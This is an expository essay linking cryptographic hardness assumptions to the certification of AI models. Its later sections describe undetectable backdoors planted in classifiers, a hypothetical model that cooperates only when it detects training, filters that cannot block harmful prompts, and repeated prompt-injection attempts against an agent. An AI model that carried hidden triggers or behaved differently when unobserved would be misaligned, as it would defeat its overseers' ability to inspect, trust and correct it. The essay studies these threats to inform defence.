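For inputs of size n, Levin's function takes the first n programs on a list of all programs. It runs each on a separate random string of n bits, stops it after n² steps, and outputs all n results. If some one-way function exists, we can turn it into one that runs within n² steps by padding its input with extra bits that it copies to the output. Some program on the list, say number 5,000, computes this padded function. From n = 5,000 on, anyone who inverts Levin's function also inverts that program, so Levin's function is one-way too.

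This removes the need to guess which function is hard to invert, but it is useless in practice. A program that computes a real candidate might be 1,000 bits long, putting it at about position 2^1000 on the list. The proof gives no security until n reaches that number, and no computer could run that many programs. For smaller n, the function runs only shorter programs, and nobody has any reason to think one of them is hard to invert.

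### Replacing what fails

If a scheme fails, its users need another one and a way to switch to it. Cryptographers call a system agile if it can change algorithms without a redesign. In TLS, for example, the browser sends a list of algorithms it supports and the server picks one, so operators can retire a broken algorithm by deleting it from their lists.

Agility also creates a risk, because an attacker who can alter the browser's list may remove the strong algorithms and leave the two sides to agree on a weak one that both still support. TLS 1.3 defends against this by making both sides authenticate a record of the whole negotiation. Its designers also removed many old algorithms so that an attacker could not force anyone to use them.

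Past migrations took many years. Browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates 12 years after the first serious attack on the function, and NIST plans to retire it completely by the end of 2030, 25 years after that attack. AI Frontiers cites a NIST estimate that integrating a new algorithm usually takes 10 to 20 years.

In October 2026, NIST published its final plan for replacing RSA and elliptic curves. The plan deprecates both after 2030 at all approved key sizes, according to the news page *Latest Quantum Security, PQC, Post-Quantum, Crypto-Agility News* (2026). Organizations may still use a deprecated algorithm if they accept the risk. NIST's 2024 draft proposed disallowing both after 2035, although the final plan keeps hybrid key exchange eligible for official validation after that year.

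Many organizations are not ready. The same page reports that US agencies had until May 2023 to list which of their systems quantum computers could break, but auditors found only one of 24 lists complete. The page also reports that an error at the certificate company eMudhra had made eight of its signing keys computable from public certificates for 17 months. Chrome and Firefox blocked the keys within hours of the discovery, but updating Linux systems and other devices could take years.

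Replacement also comes too late for messages that an attacker has already recorded. Michele Mosca, a quantum computing researcher, pointed out that some data will become readable too early if the time it must remain secret plus the time a migration takes is longer than the time until a capable quantum computer exists. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs five years to migrate would already be late if such a computer were 24 years away. Replacing signatures is less urgent in this respect, because an attacker cannot use a future computer to impersonate someone in a conversation that is already over.

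### Security without hardness assumptions

Some cryptographic tasks need no hardness assumption. Naor lists encryption with a one-time pad, authentication with a one-time key, and joint computation by several parties when most of them are honest and they have private channels to each other.

Shannon's bound makes the one-time pad hard to use, because every bit of message uses a bit of key. A video stream of two megabits per second would use 900 megabytes of key an hour, and someone has to deliver that key to both ends in secret beforehand. Soviet agencies reissued some pages of their pads in the 1940s, which let American and British codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages.

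Authentication needs far less key. Let p be a prime, and let Alice and Bob share two random numbers a and b between 0 and p - 1. To authenticate a message m, which is also a number in this range, Alice sends the tag

t = a·m + b, reduced modulo p.

Suppose p = 101, a = 17 and b = 5. The message 30 gives 17·30 + 5 = 515, and its tag is 10, the remainder when 515 is divided by 101. Eve sees 30 and 10 and wants to send the message 31 instead. The correct tag would be 10 + a, reduced modulo 101. But for every possible a, exactly one b gives the tag she saw, so all 101 values of a remain equally likely. Her guess succeeds with probability 1/101. With a prime just above 2^128, her chance is about 3 in 10^39, however fast her computer is.

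For a longer message, Alice splits the text into L numbers, uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial in a, and adds b. A forgery succeeds only if a is a root of a certain polynomial of degree at most L. That polynomial has at most L roots, so Eve's chance is at most L/p. A gigabyte contains about 2^26 blocks of 16 bytes, so a key of little more than 32 bytes limits Eve's chance of forging it to about 2^-102.

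The key is still secure for only one message. If Alice also sends the message 32, whose tag is 44, Eve can calculate a = (44 - 10)/(32 - 30) = 17 and forge a tag for any message. Widely used codes such as Poly1305 follow the same principle but use a cipher to generate b for each message. This requires less key material but brings back a hardness assumption.

Secret sharing replaces long keys with trust in several parties. To split the number 42 among five people so that any three can recover it, Alice uses a random polynomial of degree at most 2 whose constant term is 42, for example 42 + 7x + 3x² modulo 101. She gives each person one of the values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 52, 68, 90, 17 and 51. The first three people can recover the secret by computing 3·52 - 3·68 + 90 = 42. Two people learn nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret, exactly one such polynomial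 has it as the constant term and passes through their two points.

Adi Shamir published this method in 1979. AI Frontiers proposes something similar as a backup in case public-key encryption becomes impossible. Five providers in different countries would help strangers set up session keys, and at least three would have to cooperate to construct one. Each user would need initial keys delivered through a secure channel, perhaps on a physical card like the SIM in a phone. Any three providers could conspire to read users' messages, though one could not do so alone. Today's end-to-end encryption does not require users to trust providers in this way.

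### The dispute over provable security

Cryptographers who use any of these methods take for granted that a reduction to a clear assumption is worth having. Koblitz and Menezes (2007) questioned this in *Another look at "provable security"*, arguing that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often has limited relevance to the security of real systems and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers.

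Koblitz and Menezes' later overview supports this with a table of ten flawed proofs, all for schemes and results of practical importance. By their count, seven of the ten had appeared at the field's two most prestigious conferences. OCB2, a method for encrypting and authenticating data, had a published proof in 2004 and became an international standard in 2009, but in 2018 researchers found practical attacks on it. Koblitz and Menezes blame the pressure to publish. Conference reviewers have little time, and the proofs are often in appendices they are not expected to read.

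A correct proof can also describe the wrong system. A 2009 proof covered the way Bluetooth devices agree on a key, but nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann published an attack on every implementation. Each device sends the other a point on an elliptic curve, and the user compares a six-digit number on the two screens. In the proof, this number depended on both coordinates of the points, but real devices used only the x-coordinates. An attacker between the devices could therefore set both y-coordinates to zero without changing the number. A quarter of the time, both devices then got the key 0.

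Tailored assumptions have a poor record as well. In 2013 cryptographers began building ambitious schemes on multilinear maps, a new algebraic tool. They proposed four variants of the underlying hardness assumption, and attackers refuted all four. Another encryption scheme relied on a new problem that was expected to provide at least 80 bits of security, but attackers recovered the private keys for two of its proposed key sizes in 5 and 30 minutes.

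Finally, a reduction may lose so much efficiency that the theorem gives no practical assurance of security. Koblitz and Menezes report a loss of 2^504 in Regev's theorem on learning with errors, for one reasonable choice of parameters. An attack that took 2^100 steps would then give a quantum algorithm that solves the worst-case lattice problem in 2^604 steps, which would not contradict any plausible assumption about that problem's hardness.

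Some losses of security in a reduction are hard to notice. In 2006 Mihir Bellare proved a theorem about NMAC, which is closely related to the widely used authentication code HMAC. His reduction used a pair of messages that must exist but nobody knows how to find, like the advice strings that Kalai allows her adversaries. He estimated from the best ordinary attacks that NMAC with SHA-1 was secure for up to about 2^60 queries. But the theorem requires the underlying function to withstand attackers with such advice, who can do much better than ordinary attackers. Koblitz and Menezes calculate that the theorem guarantees security for at most 2^30 queries.

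In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) replied to the original criticism by arguing that cryptography needs rigour more than any other discipline. Intuition can be a useful guide in most sciences because they study normal behaviour, but an attacker acts after the designer has finished and looks for situations the designer did not imagine. Goldreich thinks errors in proofs are a reason to check them more carefully, and says, without giving a count, that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often. He also says part of the criticism should be directed at bad definitions. One old definition of secure encryption required only that the attacker could not find the key, so a "cipher" that sends the message unchanged satisfies it.

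Goldreich also argues that reductions can establish things nobody would have believed otherwise. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. People who first hear of this tend to doubt that it is possible for hard problems. A reduction shows that it is possible if one-way functions exist, and most people find it quite plausible that some processes are hard to reverse. Anyone who accepts that one-way functions exist therefore has reason to believe that these proofs do too.

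Damgård defends lossy reductions in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked a standard for RSA encryption by sending a server many altered ciphertexts. The server's error messages told him whether each decrypted message had the right format, and he gradually worked out the original message without solving the RSA problem. If the standard had had a reduction to that problem, even a very inefficient one, his attack would have given a polynomial-time algorithm for inverting RSA. Damgård concludes that a lossy reduction cannot help anyone choose a key size, but it does rule out attacks that avoid the hard problem.

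This answers part of the criticism. Bleichenbacher's attack works at every key size, so a reduction would have turned it into an algorithm that nearly everyone believes is impossible. But a reduction that loses a factor of 2^504 cannot rule out an attack that works only at the key sizes people use.

The consequences of wrong proofs have also varied. An error in the proof for RSA-OAEP, a successor to the standard that Bleichenbacher attacked, went unnoticed for seven years. Other cryptographers then found a valid, though lossier, proof for RSA, so the mistake never put users in danger. The flaw in OCB2's proof did put its users in danger. A flawed proof does not mean that a scheme is insecure, but until someone repairs it, the only evidence that the scheme is secure is that known attacks have failed.

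The two sides reverse their usual roles on random oracles. Koblitz and Menezes consider them relatively harmless because the only known failures were contrived. Goldreich would prefer to use them only as a sanity check, not as evidence of security, and he warns that what looks contrived in one setting may be natural in another. The 2025 attack on a standard proof system supports his warning, although it does not affect the signature and encryption schemes that Koblitz and Menezes mainly had in mind.

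Neither side expects practitioners to wait for a complete proof. Damgård describes an attacker who records a network's encrypted traffic and then breaks into some of the computers, choosing each target after reading what she found on the last. Nobody had proved that ordinary public-key encryption keeps her from learning about messages to the other computers, though it seems obvious that it does. A special kind of encryption makes a proof possible, but it requires extra interaction and new keys for every message. Damgård sees nothing wrong with using ordinary encryption here, as long as the people who choose it understand the additional risk.

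## Can the same assumptions make an AI system hard to certify?

Cryptography depends on functions whose structure no efficient observer can discover, and a person inspecting a trained AI model is also an efficient observer. A neural network can compute anything that a circuit of similar size can. If one-way functions exist, a network may therefore contain a computation that its inspector cannot work out, even if she can read all its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The same hardness that keeps Eve from reading Alice's messages may then keep the inspector from establishing what the network does.

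### Robust classifiers that nobody can find

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs. Changes too small for people to notice can make a good classifier give the wrong answer. A robust classifier answers correctly on almost every input and on everything within a fixed distance of it. In 2018, the best defence against very small changes still classified fewer than half the changed images in a standard test correctly. Ordinary classifiers got more than 95 per cent of unchanged images right.

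*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples. A robust classifier may not exist, though human vision suggests otherwise. Learning one may take too many training examples or too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

Robust classifiers may be hard to learn because of the computation required, rather than a shortage of examples. If one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a learner can test every candidate on the same examples and keep the one that does best. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of N, so 2^1000 candidates need about ten times as many examples as 2^100. But testing 2^1000 candidates is impossible in practice, just as an eavesdropper cannot try every key.

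To show that computation can be the obstacle, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task with data in many dimensions. In most directions the data are bell-curve noise, and the two classes differ only in a few secret directions. Suppose that along one such direction the first class takes the values -1 and 1 equally often, while the second takes the value 0 two-thirds of the time, and -√3 and √3 one-sixth of the time each. Both classes have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0, like the noise. Anyone who knows the direction can tell the classes apart, even if an attacker shifts every value by 0.3. A program that does not know it, and compares means, variances and average cubes, gets the same results in every direction. The actual construction matches many more such averages. The data also contain an easy clue to the class, which a small change can erase, so it is easy to learn a classifier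 that is not robust.

The result covers statistical query algorithms, which use slightly inaccurate answers to queries about averages over the data, never individual examples. Most standard learning methods are of this kind, including the gradient descent used to train neural networks. Bubeck and colleagues proved that any such algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in the dimension to learn a robust classifier for this task, even though one exists and a modest number of examples is enough to determine it. The proof does not rely on an unproven hardness assumption, but it does not rule out other kinds of algorithm. The few problems known to be this hard for statistical query algorithms but easy for another method all involve solving linear equations over finite fields.

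### The same barrier from one-way functions

A follow-up paper by the same three researchers and Yin Tat Lee extended the barrier to every efficient learner by assuming that factoring is hard. Its robust classifier tolerated only a constant number of changed bits, however long the input. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) removed this limit while assuming only that one-way functions exist.

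Their task uses a pseudorandom function F_k. Without the random key k, no efficient algorithm can tell its output bits from coin flips, even on inputs of the algorithm's choice. Such functions exist if one-way functions do. Each example in the task is built as follows:

1. Draw a random string x and compute the bit F_k(x).
2. For class 0, append this bit to x. For class 1, append the opposite bit.
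3. Encode the result with an error-correcting code, so that a decoder can recover it even if somebody changes an eighth of the bits.
4. Put the number of the class, 0 or 1, in front.

Anyone can classify unchanged examples by reading the first bit. An attacker can spoil this method by always setting that bit to 0. A classifier that contains k still works, because it can decode x and its partner bit, then compare that bit with F_k(x). A learner without k would have to predict F_k on strings it has never seen, so it does no better than random guessing. So a short, fast and very robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples.

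Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose a task has a robust classifier, but one efficient attacker can change the examples so that no efficient learner does much better than chance. The robust classifier can still separate the changed examples of the two classes, so their distributions must be very different, yet no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. Cryptographers already knew how to turn such a pair of distributions into a one-way function. So either an efficient algorithm can learn to withstand the attacker, or the task yields secret-key encryption. In the second case, tasks with certain additional properties also yield a weak form of public-key encryption.

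The three researchers would be very surprised if sorting photographs yielded a cryptosystem. They suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient way to find one exists but nobody has discovered it. This is a reasonable guess, but their theorem only partly supports it, because the theorem applies when a single attacker defeats every learner. If each learner instead fails against an attacker designed for that learner, the task need not yield any cryptography.

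Hardness could also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness by a security game in which an attacker with limited computing power has to find a harmful change. Under this definition, a classifier can have many weak points and still count as robust, as long as no efficient attacker can find them.

A more recent win-win result compares attackers and defenders with different amounts of computation. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved that every classification task that is sufficiently easy to learn has at least one of two things:

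- an attack of size S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, none of whom can tell the attacker's questions from natural ones;
- a defence of size S that withstands or notices every attacker much smaller than √S.

Here size means the number of gates in a circuit. The guarantees are weak. For one choice of constants, the attack makes defenders wrong on 10 per cent of questions. The defence either keeps its errors to 25 per cent or flags the attacker's questions at a rate that differs from the normal rate by at least 0.00005. Detecting a difference that small would take a very large number of questions.

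For tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text, this either-or can fail when the gap is slightly less than quadratic. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a task on which a defender who computes further after seeing the question is more robust than any model published in advance. So an inspector who examines only the fixed model could underestimate how robust the whole system is.

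### A game about backdoors

Robustness concerns mistakes that nobody planned. A backdoor is a deliberate change that makes a model behave differently on special inputs, called triggers. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, do not ask the defender to certify a whole model. She only has to decide whether the input in front of her is a trigger. Their game concerns functions that output 0 or 1:

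1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from an agreed class.
2. A random draw from this distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that gives the wrong answer on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives, with equal probability, either f and a fresh random input or f* and the trigger. She can read the function's complete description and has to tell which case she is in.

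The order of the first two steps matters. Suppose the class consists of functions that output 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker knew x* in advance, he could choose an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at a random point, along with an unrelated random input, so she could only guess which case she was in.

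If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, functions that switch from 0 to 1 at some threshold have VC dimension 1, because none of them outputs 1 on the smaller of two numbers and 0 on the larger. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's chance of winning approaches 1 if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

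The defender learns what a normal function in the class would answer. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. She evaluates the suspect function on about 200,000 random inputs, predicts its value on the given input from these examples alone, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. The sample has at most about a 20 per cent chance of including any input on which f and f* disagree. If it includes none, the examples are the same as those a normal function would give, and the prediction is wrong at most 0.5 per cent of the time on average. She repeats this with many fresh samples and takes a majority vote, which wins the game with a probability of about 98.5 per cent or more.

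If ε is instead larger than 1/1,000, the attacker can choose 1,000 inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible and change just one answer. The changed function is as normal as the original, so the defender has no evidence of the change.

Predicting from so few examples can take exponential time. But if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples, the defender can use it to make her predictions, and the whole defence becomes efficient.

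A defender can sometimes detect the trigger without learning the function. A decision tree asks one yes-or-no question about the input after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are uniformly random, and ε is 2^-60. Two trees that disagree on the trigger also disagree on every input that follows the same two paths, so the paths must contain at least 60 questions in total, and one must contain at least 30. The probability that a random input reaches a leaf that deep in the honest tree is at most 1,000/2^30, or about one in a million. The defender can therefore follow the suspect input down the tree and flag it if the path is long. This takes no more time than evaluating the tree once.

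Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of polynomial size if one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator both exist. Such an obfuscator rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equally long programs with identical behaviour it started from. The attacker's honest function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, and his backdoored version differs only in giving the opposite bit on the trigger. The correct bit looks random to anyone who cannot extract the key from the obfuscated code, so the defender cannot tell whether it has been reversed. Even with the complete program and the trigger, she wins with probability only negligibly better than one half.

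This requires more than one-way functions. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions, but breaking any one of those assumptions would leave the construction's security unsupported.

Two other impossibility results concern methods that certifiers might want to use. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will detect, and that for certain training algorithms, the trainer can plant one that even an inspector with full access to the model cannot detect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball and colleagues, 2025) shows under cryptographic assumptions that efficient filters outside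 a language model cannot reliably block harmful prompts or harmful answers.

### Does ordinary training produce such cases?

These theorems show that bad cases exist, but ordinary training may never produce them, so real networks may be easier to certify than the worst cases. The Merkle–Hellman knapsack had the same gap between worst cases and actual ones, since the NP-completeness of subset sum was no evidence that Alice's own instances were hard. Nobody has shown that gradient descent on photographs or text produces a network containing an obfuscated pseudorandom function, and Christiano and colleagues consider that outcome unlikely.

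Kaneko (2026) proved part of this objection in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor by adding examples to the training data, and the model gets information about the trigger rule only from the labels on those examples. If training on 10,000 such examples produces a model that follows the rule, a defender with 10,000 labelled examples of her own can run the same training and get a model that follows it too. Training on such examples therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

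Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of rule with a secret key. The attacker's and the defender's success rates rose together when the key was a single secret position in the input. Both success rates stayed at chance when recovering the key required solving a problem related to learning with errors.

The theorem may not help a certifier, because it requires labelled examples of triggers, and the defender may have none if triggers are rare and nobody has used one yet. It also does not cover the attackers that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues assume, who write the weights directly or manipulate the randomness used in training. A buyer who does not trust her supplier has to consider such attackers, so it helps her little that honest training would not produce the backdoor.

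Christiano and colleagues worry instead about a model that behaves cooperatively when it detects signs that it is in training and uncooperatively otherwise, and they study backdoors as an analogy for it. Here there is no human attacker, and the trigger is not drawn at random. A defence that relies on learning a normal function is then less convincing, because a similar learning process produced the problem. They also think a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers still find networks hard to reverse-engineer. But the defender may have the training data and a record of the whole training process. In their construction, a defender who had the original key could easily detect the trigger.

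These theorems concern whole classes of models. If the assumptions hold, no efficient method can find the backdoors in all circuits, but a developer can choose a type of model that somebody knows how to inspect, as the defender does with decision trees. Nobody has yet shown that such a type can match large neural networks, and Christiano and colleagues write that they lack examples of defences that use a model's internal mechanism in this way.

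### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can sometimes avoid the need for detection. Vaikuntanathan's *Cryptography and AI* describes one way to do this, from joint work with Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa. The method uses random self-reduction, the trick that turned an algorithm that solves 1 per cent of discrete logarithms into one that solves all of them.

Suppose a supplier's function should compute 7x modulo 101, but he has changed its answer on the trigger x = 20 from 39 to 0. A user who wants the answer for 20 draws a random number r, say 50, and asks for the function's values at 20 + r and at r. She gets 86 and 47, and subtracts to get the correct answer, 39, without learning whether the function has a backdoor. Each of the two inputs she submits is a random number, so it is unlikely to be a trigger, whatever the supplier planned.

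This works because the correct function is linear. Vaikuntanathan and his colleagues also have methods for functions that are close to linear, for those close to polynomials of several variables, and for some others with a different kind of simple structure. Language models are much more complicated, and it is unclear whether they have enough structure for such methods to work. Vaikuntanathan also lists as an open problem whether classifiers in general can have backdoors that are undetectable to someone with full access to the model. Such backdoors are known to be possible only for certain training algorithms.

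### Models that prove their answers

Another approach is to check each answer instead of inspecting the model. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum call their version self-proving models. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan introduce self-proving models with the example of a patient who knows that a model is 99 per cent accurate on a benchmark and wants to know whether its diagnosis of her case is correct. She cannot tell from the benchmark score, because it is an average.

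A self-proving model receives an input x and gives an answer y. It then has to convince a verifier, a fixed program that may ask it a series of questions, that y is correct. The verifier has to be more efficient than the model, and users have to trust it. The guarantee has two parts:

- **Completeness.** For inputs drawn from a stated distribution, the model gives an answer that the verifier accepts with high probability.
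- **Soundness.** For every input, the verifier rejects an incorrect answer with high probability, where the probability is over the verifier's own coin flips.

Completeness depends on how well the model was trained, and users can estimate it by testing. Soundness is a property of the verifier alone, so it holds even if the model is badly trained or has a backdoor. When triggered, a backdoored model may fail to produce an acceptable proof, but it has almost no chance of getting a wrong answer accepted.

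A simple case is a model that finds greatest common divisors. Given 8051 and 7387, it answers 83 and gives -11 and 12 as proof. The verifier checks that 83 divides both inputs and that -11 × 8051 + 12 × 7387 = 83. Any common divisor of the inputs also divides the left side of this equation, and therefore 83, so no common divisor can be larger. This verifier needs no randomness and never accepts a wrong answer. For many other problems, the verifier needs to ask several rounds of random questions.

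Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan describe two ways to train such models. Developers can collect questions, answers and accepted proofs and train the model to imitate them, or they can let the model produce its own answers and proofs and reward it whenever the verifier accepts. The second method needs no collection of proofs, but it works only if the model succeeds often enough at the start to learn from its successes.

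The main restriction is that people have to design the verifier and the proof system by hand, as Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) point out in *Neural Interactive Proofs*. They can do this for a calculation or a formal mathematical theorem, where everyone agrees what a correct answer is. A program that checks a diagnosis would need a precise definition of a correct diagnosis and a way to test for it using the information available. Today's methods would therefore give the patient in the example no proof. The obstacle is larger for a model's conduct as a whole because researchers still have no definition of alignment, as Vaikuntanathan notes, meaning that a model's goals match those of its users.

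### If the assumptions fell

Most of these barriers depend on the assumptions behind encryption. If one-way functions did not exist, an eavesdropper could read every message encrypted with a key shorter than the message. There would also be no pseudorandom functions, so Degwekar's task and Christiano's attack on general circuits would both stop working. By the converse theorem, there would also be no tasks whose robust classifiers are hard to learn in the theorem's strong sense.

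If P = NP, the inspector would gain much more. The question "Does any image within this distance of the photograph get a different answer?" is in NP, because such an image proves that the answer is yes. She could therefore use a fast algorithm to answer it for any network, and to find the image bit by bit. She could also use the algorithm to check whether a supplier's network differs anywhere from a trusted one.

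An efficient factoring algorithm would remove the barrier that Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn based on factoring, but their version based on one-way functions would still hold if any one-way function exists. Many users could therefore lose their encryption without models becoming any easier to inspect.

A few barriers do not depend on unproven assumptions. The theorem about statistical queries would still be true if P = NP, although learners could then switch to other algorithms. Degwekar and colleagues also constructed a task that has no efficient robust classifier, using a function that no efficient algorithm can compute even on average. Such functions provably exist, but nobody could efficiently generate examples of this task, so it is unlikely to arise in practice.

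The soundness of a self-proving model does not depend on a hardness assumption as long as the verifier generates its own random questions. If a developer applies the Fiat–Shamir transform so that anyone can check the proof later, soundness depends on the security of a hash function.

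## What would replace the hardness assumption in a guarantee about an AI system?

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent, a language model that can operate other programs, read suppliers' invoices and pay them. The bank wants a guarantee that nobody can trick the agent into paying the wrong account. A guarantee like those in cryptography would need a definition of failure, a class of adversaries, a secret drawn at random, and a problem assumed to be hard. It would also need a reduction that turns any successful attack into a solution to that problem, and an implementation that matches the theorem. Researchers have proposed definitions of failure and classes of adversaries for AI agents. But a trained model holds no secret that an attacker has to guess, and nobody has found a hard problem that an attacker would have to solve to trick the agent.

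### Security games for AI agents

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, propose a security game for language models and agents. A rule φ decides whether a result is acceptable, given the user's prompt and the context, which includes stored instructions, documents and the output of other programs. One version of the game has four steps:

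1. The challenger trains the model on data from a fixed source.
2. The adversary studies the finished model, including its weights, and chooses a prompt and a context.
3. The challenger runs the model on them.
4. The adversary wins if φ rejects the result.

In other versions, the adversary can alter the training data, or can send requests but cannot see the weights. A second rule excludes trivial wins, such as teaching the model that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

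Models also make mistakes when nobody attacks them. Villa and colleagues therefore call a model p-complete if it gives acceptable results with probability at least p when there is no adversary. They count only the excess failures as the adversary's advantage. If the bank's agent handles 99 per cent of honest invoices correctly and an attacker makes it fail 31 per cent of the time, the advantage is 30 percentage points.

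The game does not define φ. Villa and colleagues state that no program can compute it, because it covers whether a result is correct, useful and harmless, and people disagree about those judgments. In the encryption game, anyone can check whether the adversary guessed the bit b correctly. The bank can write a program that checks whether an account is on its approved list, but not one that recognizes every fraudulent invoice.

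Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, found the same difficulty in simple classifiers. He proposed counting a changed input as an attack only if the classifier's answer changes but the property it should detect does not. Researchers can check this for malware by running the changed file on an isolated computer to see whether it still does damage. But only people can judge whether a changed photograph still shows a cat, and researchers usually avoid asking them by limiting how far the pixels may change. Evans calls this a very unnatural limit on the adversary.

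Villa and colleagues also prove a theorem about combining two models, one that proposes results and one that accepts or rejects them. If the first is secure for one requirement, such as usefulness, and the second is secure at judging another, such as harmlessness, then the combination is secure for both. This is a reduction, since an attack on the combination gives an attack on one of the parts. But the guarantee then depends on two claims about trained models, not on a mathematical problem that outsiders have studied. The failure rates are also added together, so if each part fails in at most 1 per cent of attacks, the combination may let through a bad result in up to 2 per cent.

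Some cryptographic standards are too strict for machine learning. One definition of privacy requires that nobody can tell from a model which of two examples its training data included. Villa and colleagues show that a classifier that meets this standard cannot distinguish cats from dogs. To see why, suppose we reverse the labels on 10,000 training photographs one at a time, and each reversal changes the model's behaviour with probability at most 2^-128. Reversing all of them changes it with probability at most 10,000 × 2^-128, so the model has learned practically nothing from the labels. A useful model therefore has to reveal a little more than a negligible amount about its training examples.

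### A model has no key

An encryption scheme's guarantee limits the adversary's chance of success over a random key, which the user draws after the adversary has fixed his program. A deployed model has no such key. Its weights stay the same after training and serve every customer, so an attacker can study its behaviour for as long as he likes. Guessing one user's encryption key reveals nothing about another's, but if some invoice makes an AI agent fail, a very short program that prints that invoice defeats the agent, and anyone can copy the program.

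Training uses random numbers, and a provider can keep the weights secret, but an attacker who submits invoices and watches the results doesn't need to know them. Training a separate model for each customer might not help much either. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) point to attacks that worked on a wide range of models with different designs.

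A language model also uses fresh randomness whenever it answers. It computes a probability for each possible next word and usually draws one at random, so the same invoice may fail to fool the agent on one attempt and succeed on another. The attacker can resubmit the invoice to get new draws, so he does not have to guess them.

Suppose each of an attacker's tries has a 10^-4 chance of success, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of 100,000 tries succeeds is 1 - (1 - 10^-4)^100,000, or about 0.99995. If he were guessing a 128-bit key instead, each try would succeed with probability 2^-128. Even with 2^60 tries, more than a billion billion, he would succeed with probability at most 2^-68, or about 3 in 10^21.

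An attacker's success rate of 10^-4 per try can be low enough if the defender limits the number of tries. A thief has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN on the first try, and a cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong guesses limits the thief's total chance to 3 in 10,000. Similarly, a company that runs a model on its own computers can block customers who repeatedly try to break its safeguards. Blocking is less effective against someone with thousands of accounts, and it does nothing once the weights are public, because attackers can then search for a successful attack on their own machines.

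In practice, repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed, though less than they would if the attempts were fully independent. In November 2025 Anthropic published tests of its model Claude Opus 4.5 against instructions planted in material that the model reads. A single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, at least one of 10 succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63 per cent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance each time, the last two figures would have been 38 and 99 per cent. The gap apparently arose because some test situations were much harder to attack than others.

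Cryptography also has functions without keys, such as SHA-1. A short program that prints a SHA-1 collision has always existed, and users assumed only that nobody knew it. Phillip Rogaway proposed in 2006 that theorems about such functions should give an explicit procedure for turning an attack on a protocol into a collision. One could similarly claim that inputs which make a model fail exist but nobody can find them. Unlike a model, though, SHA-1 was designed to make collisions hard to find, and nobody found one for 22 years.

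### What random noise can guarantee

Randomness can support a guarantee even if it is not secret. In randomized smoothing, a method that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, the user makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, classifies them and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier would call 99 per cent of all possible noisy copies a cat, then no change to the original shorter than 2.33σ can alter the majority answer. The length of a change is the ordinary distance between the two images, with each pixel value as a coordinate. The user has to estimate the 99 per cent from a sample, which adds a small, known chance of error.

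This theorem needs no hardness assumption and holds against any attacker, even one with unlimited computing power. In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said the result that had surprised him most was certified robustness on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But the theorem covers only small changes to an input, and the bank's attacker can write an entirely new invoice.

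### Cryptography before Shannon

In his 2018 talk, Evans compared the attack success rates that different fields tolerate. Carlini used the comparison in the 2021 talk *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* and added the rate at which each field would consider a system broken.

| Field | Attacker's chance of success | Broken if it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 |
| Computer systems | 2^-32 | 2^-20 |
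| Machine learning | 2^-1 | 2^0 |

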